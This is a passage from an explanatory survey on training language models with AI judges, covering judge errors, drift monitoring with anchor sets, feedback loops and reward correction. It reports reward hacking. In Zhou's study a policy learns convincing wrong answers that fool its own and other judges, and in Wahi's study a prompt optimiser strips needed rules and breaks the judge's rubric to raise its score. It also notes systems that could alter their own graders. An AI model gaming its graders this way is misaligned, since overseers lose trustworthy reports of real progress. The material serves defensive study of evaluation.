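| Model judges its own answers | 13.4% | 48.3% |
| Majority vote of one model | 33.0% | 57.4% |
| Best other self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 60.4% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 71.5% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 93.2% |

According to the abstract, the ensemble improves on the best alternative by 6.2% and comes within 3.6% of training with correct answers. These are relative differences on the maths tests, and the absolute differences are 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

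On those tests, the ensemble achieved 89% of the improvement that correct answers produced, but on the arithmetic problems it achieved only 58%, even with four models instead of two. The arithmetic result is probably the better guide to a new task, because the researchers generated those problems themselves, while the maths results come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had probably seen some of the test problems before.

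Training with the ensemble also reduced the range of arithmetic problems that the model could solve. Before training, the model solved 89% of them at least once in 16 attempts. After training, this share fell to 76% with the ensemble and 60% with one model's majority vote, but rose to 96% with correct answers.

Starting both copies from the same model may limit which mistakes the ensemble can correct. Training on different questions made the copies' answers diverge, and at one point in the maths experiment the joint vote was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the average copy. By the end, that advantage had fallen to 2.1 points. Even at the start of training, the vote would not correct a mistake that both copies inherited from the starting model.

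### Judges that never see the right answer

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether judges from other companies, which may avoid shared ancestry with the model, would catch mistakes the model had learned when it was trained with itself as the judge.

Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions and judged them without an answer key. It then trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected another. Zhou repeated this process once, then tested the model on 1,319 new questions, using an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

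The policy had learned to write more convincing wrong answers. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed, it accepted far more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, so the judge hadn't simply become more lenient. The new wrong answers it accepted were shorter and well structured but had arithmetic errors. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy didn't widen, and true accuracy rose by about 3 points.

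Other judges then scored the same answers. The table also gives J, which shows how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
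| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Judges from other families mostly failed to catch the errors. Llama looks best because it still rejected 43% of wrong answers, but it also rejected 35% of right ones. Requiring all three families to agree didn't help much either. After training, the three judges all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted.

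Training against the three-judge panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%. Different ancestry therefore doesn't guarantee that judges are independent. These judges all seem to respond to how plausible an answer looks, and training against one of them teaches the policy to write answers that look plausible to the others.

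The result comes from an unusual setting, though. Zhou told the policy to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing to the judge. A similar policy that was allowed to reason was right 84% of the time, and the judge overstated that accuracy by only 9 points. The effect also varies between runs. With Gemma as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

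### Test whether a judge thinks for itself

Zhou gives a simple test of independence for tasks with a single right answer. Suppose a judge works out its own answer and accepts a response only if the two match. It will accept a wrong response only when it makes the same mistake itself, which can't happen more often than it makes any mistake at all:

false positive rate of an independent judge ≤ 1 − its own accuracy

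The judge's accuracy has to be measured on the questions that the policy got wrong, since those may be harder. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, so an independent judge of that ability should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recalculate each answer and reject any it was unsure of, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. Seeing the policy's answer must have influenced its own calculation.

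Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which the judge could still see. The false positive rate fell from 72% to 1.2%. Hiding the policy's answer worked about as well. In training runs that used the hidden-answer method as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. True accuracy stayed about the same, so the method prevented false progress but didn't teach the policy to solve more problems.

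The method depends on the judge being able to do the task. When an 8-billion-parameter judge chose the best of 16 programs, writing its own solution first reduced its overstatement from 38 to 23 points. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge got most of its own solutions wrong, and its overstatement rose from 59 to 64 points. The method also needs answers that a program can compare. If the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistakes, the judge can pass the test and still accept those mistakes every time.

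A model can judge itself much more reliably when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, finding the right expression requires a search, but checking one requires only arithmetic. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained two small Qwen models on this puzzle, using their own verdicts as rewards. The share of correct rewards dipped around step 200 as the policy exploited the judge's errors, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true performance kept rising. The risk is greater in tasks where a judge can recognise a plausible answer more easily than it can check one.

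### A wrong label in a loop that rewrites prompts

A loop can cause the same problems without changing any model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to improve its score. Most of the work was reviewing contracts. Human reviewers supplied the labels, and an AI judge compared some of the system's findings with those labels.

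One contract lacked tax clauses required by the law of its jurisdiction. The human reviewer had written that the contract broke the rules, but the program that converted reviews into labels marked it as compliant because a particular piece of text was missing from the records. The contract-reviewing model correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the model's instructions, which improved the score but left the model without the rules it needed to find the same fault in other contracts.

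In ordinary training, one wrong label among thousands usually has little effect. Here, the optimiser tried to explain and fix a single failure, and it did so with a general rule. Wahi's sets of test cases were also small, with 9 to 100 cases each, so each label had a large influence. The paper doesn't report how many contracts the change affected, so this example shows how the damage can happen but not how common it is.

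The optimiser could also damage the judge. In an early version of the system, while rewriting the instructions of a judge that scored code from 1 to 5, it replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores in the expected format, so the program that read them recorded a 3 for everything. Because a constant 3 was slightly closer to the reference scores than the judge's original scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the broken instructions.

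Those reference scores were only partly independent. Engineers had scored 15 of the 54 sets of code, and a model tuned to match the engineers' scores had scored the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that high agreement with these scores is mostly agreement with another model. A developer who audits a judge should check where the reference labels came from, since a bias shared by the judge and the labels would make both look accurate.

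### When model outputs return as training data

Outputs can also carry a bias back into training long after the judge that rewarded it has gone. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied when this stays under control. In their setting, each round adds m examples labeled by people and k examples labeled by the latest model to a growing dataset, and developers train a new model on all of it. Let δ be the most that training can shift a model's bias away from that of its data. They prove that the total added bias never exceeds:

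(m + k) / m × δ

This matches the limit of the simple loop, c / (1 − g), if c is δ and g is the share of new examples that the model labels. If the model provides 50% of new labels, the bias can grow to at most 2δ. At 80%, the limit is 5δ. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit. The proof also assumes that the kinds of input stay the same and that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does.

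Whether δ is small depends on how the model chooses its outputs. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of photos are nurses and the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A model that always picks the most likely label calls everyone a nurse. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probability calls two-thirds of them nurses, which preserves the balance of the dataset.

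Taori and Hashimoto found that training a model on its own labels can create either stable or unstable feedback loops. In an image dataset where half the pictures showed dogs, the share the model labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. Accuracy also improved because the dataset was growing.

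The results were much worse for photos of activities that the dataset associated with women. About 70% of the people in these photos were labeled female, but the first model predicted 90%. After 16 rounds it predicted 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%. These results were consistent with the theorem, because with δ at 20 points even the lower limit allowed 100%.

They also tested GPT-2, an early language model, on sentence completion, with the model writing 80% of the new examples. When it sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and their estimate was evidently too low.

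Reinforcement learning is probably more like the search than the sampling, because it shifts probability towards whatever scores best. So a developer who reuses a policy's outputs as training data shouldn't assume that δ is small, especially for habits the reward favoured.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one such habit spread through several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI saw little reason for alarm at the time. With GPT-5.4, the increase was large enough for users and employees to notice.

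Most goblin mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. These responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. But the instructions didn't explain why goblin mentions became more common from one model to the next.

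OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That figure is a share of datasets, not of outputs or individual comparisons. OpenAI didn't publish how much higher the scores were, so outsiders can't tell how strong the bias was in any one score.

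OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. The same model responds in both cases, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from using a rewarded phrase when the instructions were absent.

The habit could then return through the training data. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This fits OpenAI's account of a feedback loop, but the company published no experiment comparing models trained with and without those examples, so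 nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the increase came from the data and how much from the original reward.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. In the simple loop, removing the reward reduces c, and filtering the data reduces g. Removing only the reward could take a long time to work. If c fell to zero and g stayed at 0.9, the bias would need 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its size, compared with four if g were 0.5.

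These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction discourages the habit in Codex but doesn't remove it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction and restore the goblin references.

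## Monitor a judge for drift

Error rates measured before training can go out of date. Drift is a change over time in how a judge's scores relate to the true reward, and people use the word for three problems. The judge may change because of a new version or prompt. The judge may stay the same while the cases it scores change. Or the judge and the questions may stay the same while the policy improves and its mistakes become harder to see. Each of these can move the average score, so a developer can't tell from the training curve alone which one has happened, or whether the policy has simply got better or worse.

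### A new version or prompt

Developers often rent their judge from a provider, and providers replace models quickly. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, according to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which tested how AI reviews of scientific papers change when the model is updated. Between an earlier and a later version of Opus, the acceptance rate on 183 submissions fell by 52 percentage points. Between two versions of Gemini, it fell by 53 points on 60 submissions. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers, so chance can't explain these drops. If the verdicts had been used as rewards, the policy would have seemed to get much worse as soon as the judge was replaced.

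A new judge may rank items differently from the old one, as well as being stricter or milder. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing it on a fixed set of items from the same domain before using it. If all scores have moved by the same amount, the developer can correct for the shift. If the ranking has changed, the developer has to score the old items again, and if the scores no longer separate good items from bad ones, the new judge isn't usable. In GRPO, a uniform shift cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group average, as long as one version scores the whole group. It doesn't cancel out with pass-or-fail rewards, because a stricter judge pushes some correct responses below the pass mark.

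A newer judge is not always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models on four datasets. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 brought a robust improvement.

Silent changes to a judge are hard to confirm. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI agent that chose among 11 prompting strategies, such as reasoning step by step, and used a strategy more often when a judge preferred its results. Liu measured how far strategy preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual tasks, on a scale where 0 means no carryover and anything above about 0.5 is substantial. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average was 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, with the same protocol and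 the same named version of GPT-4o, the result was exactly 0 in all eight runs.

Liu concludes that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it. But Liu accessed GPT-4o through a reseller for both batches, and when he repeated the test through another provider on June 27, the carry-over was again about 1. The agent picked strategies at random, so an exact zero in every run looks more like a technical fault, such as verdicts that never reached the agent, than a change in the judge's preferences. The averages across all eight conditions, which also included judges from Alibaba and DeepSeek, ranged from 0 to 1.18. Liu recommends recording the judge's version and date and repeating the baseline measurement every month, which is sensible whatever caused the zeros.

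Having a judge rescore the same few items over time can catch both faults and large updates. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited twelve judges, some of them identified by aliases that a provider can redirect to a different model. Every judge scored the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, when the date changed, and at the end. This check needs no human labels, but 12 essays will probably miss a subtle change, and they can't show whether the new scores are better or worse.

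### New cases for the same judge

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. They had small language models score shopping-chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 for problems such as toxicity. Several methods regularly rewrote the judge's prompt using human scores for the conversations it had already seen. After item 214 of 500, they abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-scoring conversations.

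The table shows one of these methods, which rewrites only the scoring rubric, with a GPT judge on one type of stream.

| | Median error, in points | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| At the end | 0.52 | 25% lower |

These figures imply that the original prompt's error fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6 on the new conversations, so they were easier for the untuned judge. The tuned judge did much worse on them. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the rubric had become too specialised, but their experiments don't prove it.

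Most methods recovered only part of their earlier advantage. Rewriting the rubric whenever the average error over 20 new items exceeded a threshold gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for rewriting it on a fixed schedule. But this assumes that developers immediately have an accurate human score for every conversation, and few do. The study also used only one benchmark and three runs per condition.

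During training, the cases change whenever a developer moves on to harder questions. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which fails when their own solution is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in this study wrongly rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest. A policy trained on harder problems would therefore lose reward even on some that it solves.

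### Mistakes that become harder to see

The earlier figures on wrong answers come from the same study. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to maths problems but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95% of right answers from both, its J would be 0.63 for the weaker model and 0.12 for the stronger one.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while strong models tend to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. The researchers had another language model look for surface errors, and it found fewer in stronger models' solutions. A better judge didn't solve the problem, since GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge shrank as the models they judged got stronger.

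This comparison is between different models, not between early and late versions of one policy. A strong model's apparent mistakes may also include more correct answers to problems with a faulty key, which a judge would be right to accept. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that judges that compare answers with a key lose accuracy in the same way during training. They cite one direct measurement, from training with rubrics. With a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%, but with a strong judge there was no such trend.

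The decline isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with a judge that rewards each answer according to how likely it is to be right. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key that the judge didn't have. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. A longer run or a stronger policy might have found errors in the judge that these runs didn't.

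### Bet on a fixed set of answers

To find out whether a judge has changed, a developer can keep giving it the same items. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set, which is a set of responses that people have already scored. While the judge scores new responses, it also re-scores an anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth response. The anchors and their human scores never change, so only a change in the judge can shift the average difference between its scores and the human scores.

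With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, Li calculates:

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

The gap is 0.5 when the judge agrees with people, lower when the judge is stricter than they are, and higher when the judge is more lenient. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor, and the average gap becomes the baseline.

The test then works like gambling with an imaginary stake of 1. To test whether the judge has become stricter, the developer bets that the next gap will be below the baseline, and multiplies the stake by:

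1 + bet × (baseline − gap)

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the bet is 1.6:

| Anchor | Human score | Judge's new score | Gap | Multiply by | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 1.4 | 1.61 |

If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the expected stake stays at 1 however long the game lasts. The chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, because otherwise a gambler who always stopped there would make money on average. A stake of 100 is therefore strong evidence that the judge has changed. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas et al., 2022) reviews tests of this kind, which are called anytime-valid because the limit on false alarms holds no matter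 how often someone looks at the result or when they stop.

Li's judge scores five criteria, and each criterion needs two bets, one that the judge has become stricter and one that it has become more lenient. Li raises the alarm when any of the ten stakes reaches 100, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. The size of each bet can depend on earlier gaps but not on the next one.

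If every score fell by 0.15, each gap would fall by 0.075, and a bet of 1.6 would multiply the stake by 1.12 per anchor. The stake would reach 100 after 41 anchors. Real scores vary and the right bet isn't known at first, so detection takes longer. When Li used a stricter prompt that lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15, the median delay before detection was 370 responses, or 74 anchors.

### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

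According to Li, many teams instead compare the latest window of gaps with the baseline using a z-test at the 5% level, and repeat the test whenever a new score arrives. A z-test checks whether an average is further from its expected value than chance alone would usually explain. At this level, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

Each new test is another chance for a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Overlapping windows share most of their data, so the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising as monitoring continues. In Li's simulations, the repeated z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing changed, about the same rate as 27 independent tests would produce. When the judge did change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

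The betting test raised a false alarm in only 3% of unchanged streams. It took a median of 370 responses to detect the stricter prompt, compared with 138 for the z-test. Li also tried Page–Hinkley, a standard method for detecting changes, with its threshold set to limit false alarms to 10%. It detected a subtle version change in only 8% of runs.

### Decide whether to blame the judge

Li's system also has a main monitor, which checks the scores of new responses for a drop in quality. If the judge becomes stricter, this monitor may raise the alarm before the anchors do. Li therefore has the developer wait for a set number of further responses, called the guard window, before blaming the system that writes them. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within the guard window after the main alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the main alarm goes off, the verdict is that the system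 got worse.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot responses, with the change after response 300. The anchor set had 200 responses, and the judge re-scored one after every fifth new response. In one experiment, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. In the comparison with the z-test, which counts only alarms after the change, the figure is 58 of 60, so in the other two runs the alarm was probably a false one, raised before the judge had changed.

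That result depended on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 responses, the method caught the same change in only 7% of runs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it caught the change in only 50 of 60 runs even with the full anchor set. Li also acknowledges that the main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge could never have led it to attribute the change to the system.

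The stricter prompt was a harder test because it instructed the judge to choose the lower score when undecided between two, which could make a healthy system look worse.

| Guard window | Runs that blamed the judge, of 120 | Runs that blamed the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 responses | 91 | 29 |
| 150 responses | 102 | 18 |
| 300 responses | 110 | 10 |

In half of these 120 runs, the system had also got worse. Li still counts blaming the judge as correct in those runs, because nobody can trust the main alarm until the judge has been dealt with. But a developer who stopped investigating at that verdict would have missed the system's decline. On the summaries, a window of 300 gave the expected verdict in every run. Li reports this as 240 of 240, although the results list only 120 such runs.

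A longer guard window does not reduce accuracy in these tests, but it delays any decision that the system is at fault. Monitoring this way cost roughly 65–70% as much as having the expensive judge score every response, and 20 percentage points of that went to re-scoring the anchors.

During training, a developer usually worries about the opposite mistake, crediting the policy for a rise in reward that happened because the judge became more lenient. The anchor test covers this because it checks for shifts in both directions, but Li didn't test a main monitor that detects rising scores.

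### What anchors cannot show

Anchors can't show how well the judge handles cases unlike them. If the policy learns to write wrong answers in a style the judge tends to pass, the gap on anchors from the start of training stays the same, because the judge hasn't changed. Those anchors will also miss the judge's errors on new kinds of questions. Replacing anchors with fresh responses helps, but the developer then has to measure a new baseline.

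A change confined to one topic can also go unnoticed, because Li pools the anchors from all topics. Changes in individual scores can cancel out in the average. When Li switched to the newer Gemini model, the average score for correctness moved by less than 0.01, yet the two models gave the same score to only 70% of responses. Comparing the old and new scores item by item would reveal such changes.

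The test also misses bias that was there from the start. If the judge has always added 0.1 to long responses, that bonus is part of the baseline, and the test only detects changes from it. The developer could find the bonus by sorting the anchors by length and comparing the judge's scores with the human scores, unless the raters also preferred long responses.

### How much bias an audit shares

A developer might audit the policy with a second grader that played no part in training. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out how much this helps when the two graders share a bias. They use a coefficient λ (lambda) for how much of the first judge's bias the audit grader shares. It is 0 if the audit grader's errors are unrelated to that bias, and 1 if the developer uses the same judge in the same way. If the audit's other errors average to zero:

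audited gain = true gain + λ × (first judge's bias after training − its bias before)

A constant bias cancels out of this formula. But a bias present from the start can have a larger effect later if the policy learns to exploit it. Suppose training raises the policy's true score from 50 to 52, while the first judge's overestimate grows from 3 points to 13. The first judge's score then rises by 12 points, from 53 to 65.

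| λ | Audit score before | Audit score after | Audited gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 51.8 | 59.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 12 |

With a λ of 0.6, the audit seems to confirm two-thirds of the reported gain, but three-quarters of the gain it confirms is false. New test questions don't fix this if the grader still shares the bias.

Choosing an audit judge from another company doesn't guarantee a low λ. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the share of wrong answers accepted rose during training by 26 percentage points for the policy's own judge, 16 for Gemma and 9 for Llama, which suggests a λ of roughly 0.6 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Calculating these figures required an answer key. Chen and colleagues point out that λ can be estimated only against a grader whose errors are unrelated to the first judge's bias, such as a program that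 checks the property directly, an expert panel or a fixed labeled set. A developer can estimate λ this way on a small sample and then use the cheaper audit judge more widely, although λ may change on a different task.

Chen and colleagues also examined how researchers audit systems that they describe as recursively self-improving, meaning that the system's improvements help it make further ones. Of 90 such studies, 25 had at least some open-ended tasks. For their audits, only one of these 25 used human raters alone, four used only AI judges and 15 used a mixture of graders, while five had no separate audit. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system could change its own grader or tests, and eight of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. When the grader changes between rounds, a rising score may mean only that the grading got easier. The counts are approximate, because an AI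 assistant did most of the classification and agreed with the final, human-checked labels on only 81% of items in a sample.

### Label a fresh sample every week

Fresh human labels show how well the judge handles new responses, which a fixed anchor set can't measure. If the judge agrees with people less on new responses but just as much on the anchors, the questions or the policy have probably changed, not the judge. To find out which, a developer can have people label the current policy's responses to the original questions. If the judge still agrees with people on those, the new questions are the likelier cause.

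*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Netflix that uses fresh labels. A language model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and a judge rejects bad ones or sends them back for revision. The judge assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people rated about 300 of these, including some the judge had passed at once, some that had needed revision and some it had rejected. The sample favoured new titles, where drift was most likely to appear first.

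At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority label counted as correct. Kong and colleagues compared the judge with the individual raters on three measures: the share of bad explanations it caught, the share of good ones it passed, and how often it rejected a bad explanation for the right reason. If the judge fell more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, the system raised an alert. After human review, the alert would lead to a new scoring rubric.

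Raters disagree more on hard cases, so the limit adjusts to difficulty, but it also loosens when raters are inconsistent. If three raters catch 95%, 85% and 75% of bad explanations, the average is 85% and the standard deviation is 10 points, so a judge that catches only 65% doesn't trigger an alert. The estimate of a judge's catch rate is also imprecise when few explanations are bad. If a sample of 300 contains 30 bad explanations and the judge catches 85% of them, the margin of error is about 13 points.

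No alert occurred during a five-week trial with tens of millions of Netflix members. This is consistent with a stable judge, but a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. The process for updating the rubric after an alert has never run in live use. Kong and colleagues also treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the model writing the explanations has got worse. The share would also fall if the judge had become stricter, and re-scoring a fixed set of old explanations would help distinguish the two causes.

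The people reading the samples found problems that the three measures didn't detect. Some explanations met every required criterion but were still confusing. Others compared two stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. The judge and the raters worked from the same guidelines, so both could approve a flawed explanation if the guidelines didn't rule it out. When a problem recurred, Netflix's writing experts revised the guidelines and the team tuned the judge again.

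## Correct the signal, and know what a correction cannot fix

If a grader's errors are random and a developer knows how often they occur, simple arithmetic can remove their effect on the average reward. The observed reward averages FPR + J × true reward, so solving for the true reward gives:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

This is called backward correction, and the idea comes from work on noisy labels by Natarajan and colleagues in 2013. The pass-rate correction for AI judges applies the same formula to an average instead of to individual scores.

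Suppose a grader has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30%, so J is 0.6. The correction turns a reward of 1 into 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a reward of 0 into −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17. A right response then earns 1.5 in 70% of cases and −0.17 in the rest, for an average of 1, while a wrong response earns 1.5 in only 10% of cases, for an average of 0.

The corrected rewards are right only on average. A wrong response that the grader accepts now earns 1.5 instead of 1, so individual mistakes get bigger. The variance of a right response's corrected reward is FNR × (1 − FNR) / J², which grows quickly as J shrinks. The table assumes that the two error rates are equal.

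| Each error rate | J | A 1 becomes | A 0 becomes | Variance | Scores to average for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 44 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 | 130 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 600 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 | 2,500 |

### GRPO cancels the correction

Backward correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes the FPR term and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling by J. If 5 of 16 responses earn the higher reward, the advantages are the same whether the two rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.5 and −0.17.

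El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this problem in two ways. The first uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. The second keeps GRPO but divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. With the grader above and a policy that is right 25% of the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.52. The grader's errors contribute 0.33 of that, and the remaining 0.19 is the variance of the true rewards.

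Their experiments used one pair of error rates for all questions. In that case, the Dr. GRPO version only increases the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the earlier example with a J of 0.7, lowering the penalty from 0.5 to 0.35 had the same effect. A developer who already tunes the penalty may therefore gain little from estimating the error rates.

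On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points for two small models, each trained with two different reward models. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

Some of these gains may be luck. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with the correction but without the new divisor, which should leave the advantages unchanged. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. If runs with the same advantages can end 3.7 points apart, a gain of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence that the correction helps. In another test, a model trained with artificial flips and the correction reached 71.0%, while the same model trained without flips reached 65.7%. The researchers suggest that the correction may also act as regularization,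 but chance could explain part of this difference too.

The researchers estimated the error rates using about 1,500 problems with known answers, a fifth of the training set. For half of these, they created wrong answers by changing numbers in the right ones. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than these altered answers, so the true FPR during training could be higher than the estimate.

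### When only one error rate is known

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) derives a backward correction and a forward correction. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It aims to keep the average update in the right direction but lets its size shrink. With an FNR of 30%, for example, a rewarded response could get a weight of 0.3 and a rejected one −0.7. Correct responses then average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Whatever the false positive rate (FPR) is, wrong responses average −J (where J = 1 − FPR − FNR), so training pushes only against wrong responses.

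According to Gupta and Joshi, a developer can estimate the FNR during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections. When the checker rejected right answers because of their format, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The smaller gain is unsurprising, because a rule-based checker can leave little to correct. The one that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was already about 0.9.

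Using more compute is a poor substitute for a better signal. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of two small Qwen models and increasing the number of responses per question. Models trained with noisy rewards remained less accurate than those trained with clean rewards, even with far more responses.

### Wrong keys need new keys

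Zhu and Kang gave forward correction the true error rates and tested it on maths problems where half the answer keys were the model's own mistakes. Neither this method nor four other modified algorithms beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. On the database questions with human errors, forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below training on the repaired examples.

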